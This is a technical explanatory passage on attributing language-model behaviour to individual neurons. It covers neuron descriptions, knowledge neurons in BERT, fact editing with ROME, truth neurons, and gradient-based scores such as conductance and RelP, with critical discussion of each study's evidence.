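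Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their descriptions suggest. One task was to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". Suppose one replaces the activations of some neurons with the values they have when the sentence is about France. If those neurons carry the location, the model should answer "Paris" instead of "Ottawa". The researchers used similar tasks for numbers, verbs and expressions of time. They selected between 1 and 100 percent of neurons in three ways:

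- by how well a description of the concept scored for them
- by how closely their activations on the test inputs matched the concept
- at random

On most tasks, neurons selected by description did no better than random ones. Numbers were the exception, though selecting neurons by their activations still worked much better. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Changing a single neuron was not enough on any task tested.

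So the activations contained information about which neurons mattered, much of which was missing from the descriptions. The comparison favours the activations, though, because the researchers measured them on the test inputs, whereas the descriptions came from a general collection. OpenAI had already warned that its descriptions covered only what a neuron responds to, not its later effects. One way to describe those effects is to look at the tokens a neuron promotes.

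### Looking below the top

Starting with a neuron's top passages can produce better descriptions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, compared descriptions based on five top examples with descriptions based on five random ones. For neurons that respond to text, the average score was 0.240 with top examples and 0.149 with random ones. But the descriptions were tested only on other examples from the same neuron's top 20, so the results don't show which descriptions were better for weaker activations.

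*Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, criticises existing studies in which paid annotators judge neuron descriptions. These studies usually show annotators only the highest-activating inputs, which makes the results unreliable. Other researchers have reported that a neuron's influence on the output is spread fairly evenly over all inputs, which would mean that the top examples account for only a small part of it.

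The subject of the texts that activate a neuron can also change with the strength of the activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) sorted Llama neurons' activations on news articles by topic and found that each topic's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. For the neurons most relevant to a topic, its curve overlapped little with the others, so a middling activation could indicate one subject and a high activation another. For the least relevant neurons, the curves overlapped heavily. Some polysemantic neurons in GPT-2 had completely overlapping curves, so their activation strength doesn't help separate the meanings.

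PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), takes texts from several high percentiles of a neuron's activations instead of only the top, groups them by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. The invented neuron above could get one description for baseball and another for contracts, provided the percentiles are low enough to include the contract texts.

Grouping texts by meaning may not suit every neuron. The passages that most activate the neuron that fires on "ab" are about shareholders, datasets and black holes. PRISM might put these into separate groups and describe three topics, although the neuron responds to a single pattern of letters.

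*NeuronScope* (2026) adds a step that could catch such mistakes. Language models first propose many descriptions based on high-activation passages, split them into simple parts and group the parts by meaning. They then revise each description repeatedly, using the neuron's activations as feedback. If a description mentioned only black holes, the feedback could show that most texts about black holes don't activate the neuron.

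Scoring has also changed. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for writing descriptions that hold for a broader set of activating texts. One score from the same research group, EleutherAI, is available on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model internals. To produce this score, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens highlighted, then predicts whether those tokens should activate the feature. The activating texts are drawn from across the full range of activations, and the other texts have the same proportion of tokens highlighted at random. A description that mentions only baseball could score well on the invented neuron's top 20 passages, but it would lose points under this method on texts about contracts.

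## Knowledge neurons: integrated gradients inside BERT's MLP layers

A description of the texts that activate a neuron gives little idea of which answers the neuron affects. Integrated gradients can measure that effect by treating the activations in a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network and attributing the output to them. Dai and colleagues did this in BERT's MLP layers to find the neurons behind facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They called the method knowledge attribution and the neurons it finds knowledge neurons.

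### Scaling one neuron or a whole layer

Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's activation at the blank, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when one fixes that activation at $w$. The neuron's score is

$$\text{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

This is the usual integrated gradients formula with a baseline of zero. The prompt stays the same, whereas conductance, a related method, changes the input and measures how much of the effect passes through the neuron. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps, using right endpoints.

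The formula in the paper changes a single neuron and leaves the others in its layer alone. Since only one feature moves, completeness gives

$$\text{Attr}=P(\bar w)-P(0).$$

The exact score therefore equals the neuron's ablation score, as it did for words in sequential integrated gradients. Ablation would give the exact scores with one forward pass per neuron, plus one for the unchanged model.

Alternatively, one can scale all 3,072 neurons in a layer together, following a straight path through the space of the layer's activations, as Apollo Research describes. The layer's scores then add up to the drop in probability from setting all its neurons at the blank to zero, and each backward pass gives the gradients for the whole layer.

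The running time suggests that Dai and colleagues scaled all the neurons in a layer together, not one at a time. They needed 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts. With 20 steps per prompt, scaling BERT's 36,864 neurons one at a time would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or 500,000 per second. Scaling each of the twelve layers as a whole would take 2,160, or about 160 per second, which is much more realistic.

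Scaling neurons separately or together can change which ones are selected. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.8 if at least one of two neurons in a layer is active, and 0.1 if neither is. Both neurons score zero when scaled separately, because the other neuron keeps the probability at 0.8. They can score 0.35 each when scaled together, which adds up to the full difference of 0.7. If the probability is 0.8 only when both neurons are active, and 0.1 otherwise, they score 0.7 each when scaled separately, which adds up to twice the difference, and again 0.35 each when scaled together.

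Even with whole layers, completeness holds only within each layer, because each layer's baseline switches off only that layer's neurons. If a neuron in layer 9 affects the answer by activating one in layer 10, both layers' totals include that effect, so the twelve totals aren't parts of a single quantity.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

A neuron might score highly because it helps with the grammar of a prompt or responds to one of its words. Dai and colleagues assumed that such neurons would differ between phrasings of a fact, while the neurons for the fact itself would stay the same. Their procedure has four steps:

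1. Write several prompts that express the fact and leave out the answer.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20 percent of the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that remain for more than 70 percent of the prompts.

The prompts came from PARAREL, a collection of sentence templates written by experts. Several templates can express the same relation, such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]". Dai and colleagues used 34 relations with an average of 8.63 templates each, which gave 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts.

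"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. This number is partly a result of the procedure, which raised or lowered the 70 percent threshold for each relation in steps of 5 points until the average was between two and five neurons. It therefore doesn't show that BERT needs only about four neurons to store a fact.

Some facts don't seem to have a stable set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) calls these "inconsistent knowledge" and says earlier research had assumed every fact could be localised. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* With the threshold at 70 percent, facts about people's fields of work had an average of only 0.17 neurons, so most had none. For another relation, the average was more than ten.

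### The comparison with raw activation

As a control, Dai and colleagues scored each neuron by its activation and followed the same selection procedure. They also collected texts from the web to see when the selected neurons were active. The first group mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer masked. The second group mentioned the subject but not necessarily the answer, with random words masked. A third group consisted of random prompts.

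| Measure | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
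| Average activation, texts with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation, texts with the subject | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation, random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

Attribution clearly found neurons with more influence on the answer. The last three rows help explain why ranking by activation did so badly. The neurons it selected were almost as active on random prompts as on texts about the fact, and nearly half of them were the same for unrelated facts. They seem to be active most of the time. Subtracting each neuron's usual activation before ranking would probably have removed many of them and made a stronger control. The experiment shows that high activation is a poor sign of influence, but it doesn't test how well choosing neurons that fire selectively on a fact would work.

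The test also favours attribution, because a neuron's score measures or approximates the effect of setting it to zero, and Dai and colleagues tested the neurons by doing just that. They don't describe using separate prompts for the test, so some of the 29 percent may come from choosing neurons that happened to matter on those prompts.

In a forum thread about the first version of the paper by Dai and colleagues, a commenter named Paul doubted that the attribution method mattered much. He suggested that searching directly for neurons whose removal harms the answer might work even better. When the formula scales one neuron, the two approaches give the same result apart from numerical error. He also thought the doubling experiment added little, because amplifying any neuron with a large gradient on a prompt should raise the answer's probability.

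The percentages are relative changes. If "Dublin" has probability 0.8, a fall of 29 percent leaves it at about 0.57, so it is still BERT's first choice. Paul made this point about the first version, which reported a fall of about 40 percent from roughly six neurons. Another participant replied that finding the first 40 percent of where a fact is stored would still be progress. But a 40 percent fall in probability doesn't mean the neurons hold 40 percent of the fact, since removing any necessary part of a computation can have a large effect.

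The basic result seems reproducible. The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* repeats the suppression and amplification experiments on an uncased version of BERT, with similar results. Suppression affected supposedly unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original paper, perhaps because some of them expressed the same fact under a different label. The repository also extends the method to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. These models may need several tokens for an answer, so the code repeats the calculation for each token and averages the scores.

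### Rewriting and erasing facts

Dai and colleagues then used the neurons to change what BERT predicts. For each neuron behind a fact, they edited the value vector $v$, which determines what the neuron writes to the residual stream:

$$v\;\rightarrow\;v-t+8t'.$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the embeddings of the old and new answers. If the neuron's activation is 2, the edit adds $-2t+16t'$ to its output at the blank, which pushes BERT towards the new word. To limit side effects, the edits changed only neurons shared by fewer than 10 percent of the facts with the same relation.

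They tried this on ten facts per relation, each time picking a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. BERT's top prediction changed in 48.5 percent of cases and became the new answer in 34.4 percent. Editing the same number of random neurons changed the top prediction in 4.7 percent of cases and never produced the new answer.

Random neurons are an easy control to beat. Most neurons are close to inactive on any one prompt, and an inactive neuron adds almost nothing to the layer's output, so editing its value vector has little effect. Paul expected the edit to work, at least crudely, on any active neuron. The paper's first version had only three examples of such edits, and he suspected the effect was unreliable. The later success rates address his complaint about missing numbers, but addressing the rest of his objection would require editing neurons that are active on the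 prompt and have low attributions.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct words lower probabilities.

| Erased relation | Its perplexity before | Its perplexity after | Other relations before | Other relations after |
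|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 120.3 | 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 143.6 | 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 120.1 | 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | 138.0 | 151.9 |

Erasing a relation's neurons always harmed predictions for that relation much more than for the others, so the neurons are fairly specific to it. But BERT predicted two of these relations poorly even before the erasure. If the perplexity covers only the missing word, a value of 1,450 before the erasure means the correct birthplace typically had a probability of about 0.07 percent. BERT predicted citizenship best, with a typical probability of about 3.6 percent for the correct answer, and the erasure lowered it only to about 2.6 percent. This falls well short of removing personal information from a model, one of the uses Dai and colleagues had in mind.

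### Knowledge or word patterns?

Niu and colleagues applied the same procedure to grammar. They used sentences in which a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") has to agree with a noun, as in "those horses". They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs into 1,000 sentences to vary the context.

The results looked much like those for facts. Neuron 2096 in layer 10 was among the selected neurons for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of those with "that", but for no plural pairs. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 was selected for every pair with "these" or "those" and for no singular pairs. The tutorial *Knowledge Neuron Suppression* includes short code that sets neuron 1094 to zero at the blank and compares the probabilities before and after.

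Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words too, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones, so its effect extended beyond the four words used to find it. Zeroing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

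They also found that editing such neurons rarely changed which word BERT preferred. In one case, the probability of "this" more than quadrupled and that of "these" fell by more than half. Yet across four sets of sentences, edits reversed the choice between the correct and incorrect form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Large relative changes often don't affect the choice because the correct word starts out much more probable. If "these" has probability 0.1 and "this" has 0.001, halving the first and quadrupling the second still leaves "these" more probable, at 0.05 to 0.004.

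The method was also unreliable at editing facts in other models. Niu and colleagues cite tests on one dataset in which it produced the desired answer 11 to 23 percent of the time. On another dataset, it succeeded 48 percent of the time with T5-XL and less than 2 percent with GPT-J. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

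The grammar result alone doesn't count against Dai and colleagues, who said their method could apply to other kinds of knowledge. They also expected some neurons to express grammar, so they compared several phrasings. The small number of reversed choices is a stronger objection, though it could mean that a fact or rule depends on many more neurons than the procedure selects. Dai and colleagues suggest including more neurons to raise the success rate.

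Their results on web texts can't distinguish knowledge from word patterns either. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on texts that stated the relation, but those texts also contained the word "capital". As Paul pointed out, a neuron selected on prompts with "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" would probably be less active when one of these words was missing, whether or not it stored the fact.

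Niu and colleagues proposed two tests that a word pattern should fail. To pass the first, a model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital must also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". To pass the second, a model edited to change who treats a toothache must also change its answer for "tooth pain". They applied these tests to Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME makes a small change to the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a subject.

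| Model and relation | Edited prompt | Reversed or reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, capital cities (two datasets) | 96–99.8% | 24–25% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, capital cities (two datasets) | 100% | 33–34% |
| GPT-2 XL, field of work | 99.8% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, field of work | 100% | 58% |

ROME almost always changed the model's answer to the edited prompt, but the change often didn't carry over to related prompts. The reversal test may be too strict. After the edit, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Rome is the capital of Italy, but the edit didn't rule that out. The second test avoids this problem because someone whose field is linguistics is a linguist. The edited models failed to make this kind of inference in more than 40 percent of cases.

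### Whether finding a fact helps to change it

Researchers often check that they have found the right neurons or layers by editing them and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, cite the work on knowledge neurons as an example. They object that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary or the best one, because editing elsewhere might have worked just as well.

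They tested this with causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used to choose layers for ROME. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", save its internal vectors, and note the probability of "Seattle", which was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
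3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those outputs are taken to contain.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing a different layer each time. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

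The tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well edits there scored, although the two should rise together if facts are easiest to change where tracing locates them. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. Knowing which layer was edited explained 94.7 percent of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent.

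That last figure is less striking than it seems. ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible increase at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models. They also tried four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was clearly related to success in only one of them, where the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, much as tracing does. Even there, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer worked better.

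One possible explanation is that each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. An edit to one layer can therefore add a new answer that outweighs the old answer from another layer, while the old fact may still be where tracing found it.

These experiments concern causal tracing of layers, so they don't show that knowledge attribution chooses the wrong neurons. *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods as ways of choosing where to edit. Causal tracing generally led to more successful edits, while integrated gradients led to less damage to unrelated knowledge. The comparison doesn't include a fixed choice of layer as a control, so it can't resolve Hase and colleagues' objection.

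Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of how a model works may not always help people change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues agree with the tracing results but reject this conclusion. They think current methods fail because they edit only the MLPs, and that understanding the whole circuit, including attention, would give better control. They don't demonstrate an edit based on the whole circuit.

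### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) later looked for neurons that matter across many questions instead of for a single fact. They tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to tempt models into false answers. Each question came with one correct and one incorrect option, labelled A and B in random order. A neuron's score was its attribution for the correct label minus its attribution for the incorrect one. By linearity, this equals its attribution for the difference between the two labels' probabilities, so a neuron that only makes the model more likely to answer with a letter gets little credit.

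They scored neurons in both the MLP and attention modules, using only questions the model answered correctly. As with knowledge neurons, they kept those that stood out on many examples, here at least 40 percent. They selected neurons on half of the data and used the other half to test whether the average difference in attribution was above zero, which reduces the risk of choosing neurons that stood out by chance.

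The table shows the models' accuracy before and after Li and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero. They did not use MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to choose the neurons.

| Model | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, unchanged | TruthfulQA, random neurons off | TruthfulQA, truth neurons off | MMLU, unchanged | MMLU, truth neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
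| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 51.9% | 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 61.3% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% | 58.7% | 55.7% |

The drop on TruthfulQA was statistically significant for every model, and switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the neurons matter for this task, but the evidence that they encode truthfulness is weaker. Guessing gives 50 percent on a question with two options, and four of the six models ended up within a percentage point of that. The models may have become more inclined to give false answers, or they may have lost some ability that the task requires, such as comparing two options.

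OLMo 2 7B illustrates the problem. It already scored close to chance on TruthfulQA, so its score there could not fall much, but switching off the 655 neurons selected for it lowered its MMLU score by almost 23 points, which looks like general damage. Li and colleagues had noticed that selecting too many neurons made models worse at following instructions, so they adjusted the selection threshold by hand for each model.

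Llama 3.1 8B provides the best evidence for truth neurons. Switching off only 37 neurons lowered its accuracy to 43.3 percent, clearly below guessing. Since the order of the options was random, a preference for one letter can't explain this, and the model must have favoured the false answers to some extent. But TruthfulQA's false answers are often common misconceptions, so the neurons might help the model avoid familiar but wrong statements without representing truth in general.

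## Scoring hidden neurons in current language models

Knowledge attribution keeps the prompt fixed and raises a neuron's activation from zero. In an ordinary run, though, a neuron's activation changes only because the text changes. An older approach instead moves the input along the usual path and measures how much of the change in output passes through each neuron. Researchers now use several versions of both ideas on language models and call them all integrated gradients, even though they can give the same neuron different scores.

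### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, defined the conductance of a neuron $y$ for an input feature $i$ as

$$\text{Cond}_i^y(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This is the integrated gradients formula with the gradient split by the chain rule. The first derivative is how fast the output changes with the neuron, and the second is how fast the neuron changes with the feature. Both are evaluated at the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ on the path. Summing the conductances over all features gives the neuron's total conductance.

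Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a much cheaper form of this total. As $\alpha$ grows, each feature moves at the rate $x_i-x'_i$, so by the chain rule the neuron's activation moves at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{d\alpha}=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

Substituting this into the sum of the conductances gives

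$$\text{Cond}^y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_k\,(y_k-y_{k-1}),$$

where $y_k$ is the activation at step $k$. At each step, one multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous step. A single backward pass provides the gradients for every neuron, so scoring all of them costs about as much as scoring the input tokens. The original form scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applied the cheaper form to cross-encoders, which are transformers that read a search query and a document together and score how well they match.

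The conductances of all the neurons in a hidden layer add up to $F(x)-F(x')$ when every path from input to output passes through that layer. A transformer's MLP neurons do not meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past each MLP. The conductances of one MLP's neurons therefore add up only to the part of the difference that passes through that MLP. As with knowledge attribution, the totals for different MLPs can overlap.

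Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores: the activation, the activation times its gradient, and "internal influence", which averages the gradient along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in activation. Each of these can go wrong in a simple case. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so it can't show that a neuron lowers the output. If a neuron's value goes from 0 to −1 and the output simply copies it, internal influence is +1 although the output has fallen. And if the output is $\text{ReLU}(y-1)$ and $y$ rises from 0 to 1.1, gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the actual rise of 0.1. (Their own version of the last example uses a value just below 1, where the gradient is really zero.)

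They then tested the scores on an image classifier, using its 5,484 filters as units. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In the first test, they switched off high-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the scores with the drops in the output. In the second, they trained small classifiers to tell five kinds of image apart using only the highest-scoring filters, and averaged the accuracy over four sets of labels.

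| Score | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation did best in the first test. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to the test itself, because removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient over a large step. Conductance did best in the second test, and its lead was clearest when only five filters were available. Switching off an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance was enough to change the classifier's answer, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. Switching off the top ten filters by internal influence changed the answer for only 5 images.

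### One example, several scores

Language model researchers rarely use conductance. They mostly use two similar methods, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs and IG-activations. A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 2 and drives two neurons,

$$h=\text{ReLU}(x-1),\qquad g=x,$$

and the output is their product, $F=h\,g$. At $x=2$ the activations are 1 and 2, so the output rises from 0 to 2.

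The gradient of $F$ with respect to $h$ is $g$, and the gradient with respect to $g$ is $h$. The conductance of $h$ accumulates only while $h$ changes, as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. Over that stretch $g$ averages 1.5 and $h$ rises by 1, so the conductance of $h$ is 1.5. The neuron $g$ changes throughout, but $h$ is zero for the first half, so the conductance of $g$ is only 0.5. The two scores add up to 2.

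IG-inputs, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, follows the same path but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the total change in activation afterwards:

$$\text{IG-inputs}(y)=\big(y(x)-y(x')\big)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\bigg|_k.$$

The average now includes the first half of the path, where $h$ stays at zero. Over the whole path $g$ averages 1, so $h$ gets 1 and $g$ still gets 0.5. The total is 1.5, less than the rise in the output. If every neuron's activation changed at a constant rate, IG-inputs and conductance would be identical. Arora and colleagues call the path integral in IG-inputs "misspecified", but accept it as a reasonable approximation when the rate is fairly constant.

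IG-activations, from Samuel Marks and colleagues, treats neurons as inputs. It keeps the real prompt and moves the activations from their baseline values to their actual ones, much as knowledge attribution does. If $h$ moves alone while $g$ stays at 2, $h$ scores 2. The score for $g$ is also 2 if it moves alone while $h$ stays at 1. If both move together in a straight line, each scores 1.

| Method | Score of $h$ | Score of $g$ | Sum |
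|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| IG-activations, each neuron alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| IG-activations, both together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Attribution patching, in the last row, takes the least compute. It approximates activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the effect on the output, using one forward pass per neuron. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by its gradient on the real prompt. This is gradient times input applied to hidden units, with the other prompt as the baseline. The estimate is exact here, as gradient times input was in the worked example with two inputs. Taking the gradient at the baseline instead would make both scores zero.

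As with knowledge attribution, moving the neurons' activations separately gives their ablation effects, and moving them together divides the output between them. Conductance gives $h$ more because the output rises only after $h$ becomes active, so conductance scores also depend on how the text activates the neurons. Only conductance and the joint version of IG-activations divide the whole change in output, though none of these scores is wrong as a description.

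Numerical error can obscure these differences. With ten steps and right endpoints, conductance gives 1.6 and 0.6, which add up to 2.2 instead of 2. Ten steps is a common choice for hidden neurons, but many texts needed far more when Makino and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa.

### RelP: one backward pass without an integral

RelP (relevance patching) avoids the integral by changing how credit flows backwards. Jafari and colleagues published it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that pass scores back layer by layer. The model runs forward as usual, but the backward pass treats parts of the computation as constants:

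- The normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. RelP holds that number fixed.
- The SiLU function multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP holds the factor fixed.
- Each attention head takes a weighted sum of vectors from different positions. RelP holds the weights fixed.

With these parts fixed, normalisation and attention are linear. For a linear function without a constant term, gradient times input adds up to the output, and the gradient is the same everywhere on the path, so integrating it would give the same result.

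Llama's MLP neurons need a further rule because each activation is a product of two factors that both depend on the incoming vector $z$. With the SiLU factor fixed at $s$, the activation is

$$n(z)=s\,(a\cdot z)(b\cdot z).$$

Doubling $z$ quadruples $n$. For any function that scales with the square of its input, Euler's theorem gives

$$\sum_i z_i\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial z_i}=2\,n(z),$$

so gradient times input passes back twice as much credit as the neuron has. If the two factors are 3 and −2, the activation is −6, but the coordinates of $z$ would receive −12 in total. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product. Without this *half rule*, credit would double each time a path went through an MLP.

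The half rule gives exactly the same result as integrated gradients from a zero baseline, as long as the SiLU factor stays fixed. At the point $\alpha z$, the gradient of $n$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient at $z$. Since $\alpha$ averages one half from 0 to 1, the average gradient along the path is half the gradient at $z$. In the example above, RelP would give $h$ and $g$ a score of 1 each, the same as moving both together.

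Every step passes back exactly the credit it receives, so the total stays equal to the output from layer to layer, and RelP satisfies completeness with one backward pass. The proof by Arora and colleagues covers scores measured from zero, but not scores measured from another prompt, because the fixed parts come from the real prompt only. For example, if $h$ goes from 1 to 2 and $g$ from 1 to 3, their product rises by 5, but the half rule gives $h$ a score of 1.5 and $g$ a score of 2, a total of 3.5.

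Fixing the attention weights also means that RelP's scores leave out any effect a neuron has on the answer by changing which words a later attention head takes information from.

### Finding the neurons behind "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues tested these scores on subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The target is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Four sets of sentences cover a plain subject, a noun after a preposition ("The secretaries near the cars"), and two arrangements of relative clauses ("The athlete that the managers like"). For each set, they averaged the scores over 300 training pairs, took the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

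They used two measures. Let $m(S)$ be the average logit difference when the units in the set $S$ work normally and all others stay at their mean activation. For a circuit $C$ in a model with units $M$,

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad
\text{circuit completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness is the fraction of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every unit outside the circuit is set to its mean, and circuit completeness is the fraction that remains when the circuit's own units are set to their means instead. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and drops to 0 when every unit is at its mean. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9, and if the rest of the model gives 0.4 without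 it, its circuit completeness is 0.1. A circuit that leaves out backup units has a higher circuit completeness, because those units can still produce some of the preference without it.

Much recent work studies the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection. Researchers hope each feature has one clear meaning. The autoencoders in this experiment had eight times as many features as the activation vector had coordinates. The sum never matches the original vector exactly, so an error term makes up the difference.

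Earlier comparisons had usually represented neurons by the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations instead, which made circuits about 100 times smaller when scored with integrated gradients. They attribute this to the nonlinearity, which makes single coordinates more likely to be meaningful. The distribution of the scores fits this explanation. Hidden activations had more extreme scores than other units, so fewer of them were needed to account for the same effect. The important hidden activations were spread throughout the model's layers, while the important MLP outputs were mostly in the last two. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

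Circuits chosen by integrated gradients still had to be somewhat larger when built from neurons than from autoencoder features. RelP closed most of this gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. That count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units, but it is still a tiny fraction of the model's neurons. RelP used one backward pass per example, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

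The comparison favored the autoencoders in one respect, because an error term could count as a single unit in a circuit even though it is a whole vector of leftover activity. The autoencoders' features may still be easier to interpret, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues concede that their circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

RelP kept its lead when the researchers gave the methods only one sentence from each pair and measured scores from a baseline of zero. This matters because most behaviours don't come with matched prompts. The lead held whether the researchers set the unused neurons to their means or to zero. All of these results concern one grammatical rule, and the training and test sentences were built from the same templates, so the results don't show that 200 neurons would be enough for agreement in ordinary text.

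The comparison between RelP and integrated gradients is also limited because it used only the IG-activations version. The printed formula moves one neuron at a time but, as with knowledge attribution, the small number of backward passes suggests that large groups moved together. The result therefore favours RelP over one way of running integrated gradients, but doesn't show how RelP compares with conductance or IG-inputs.

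### Connections and a question about Dallas

A circuit also includes the connections between neurons. To score a connection, one treats the later neuron's activation as the output and attributes it to the earlier neuron. Arora and colleagues then convert the result into a share of the final logits:

$$\text{flow}_{s\to t}=\frac{\text{score of }s\text{ for }t}{\text{activation of }t}\times\text{score of }t.$$

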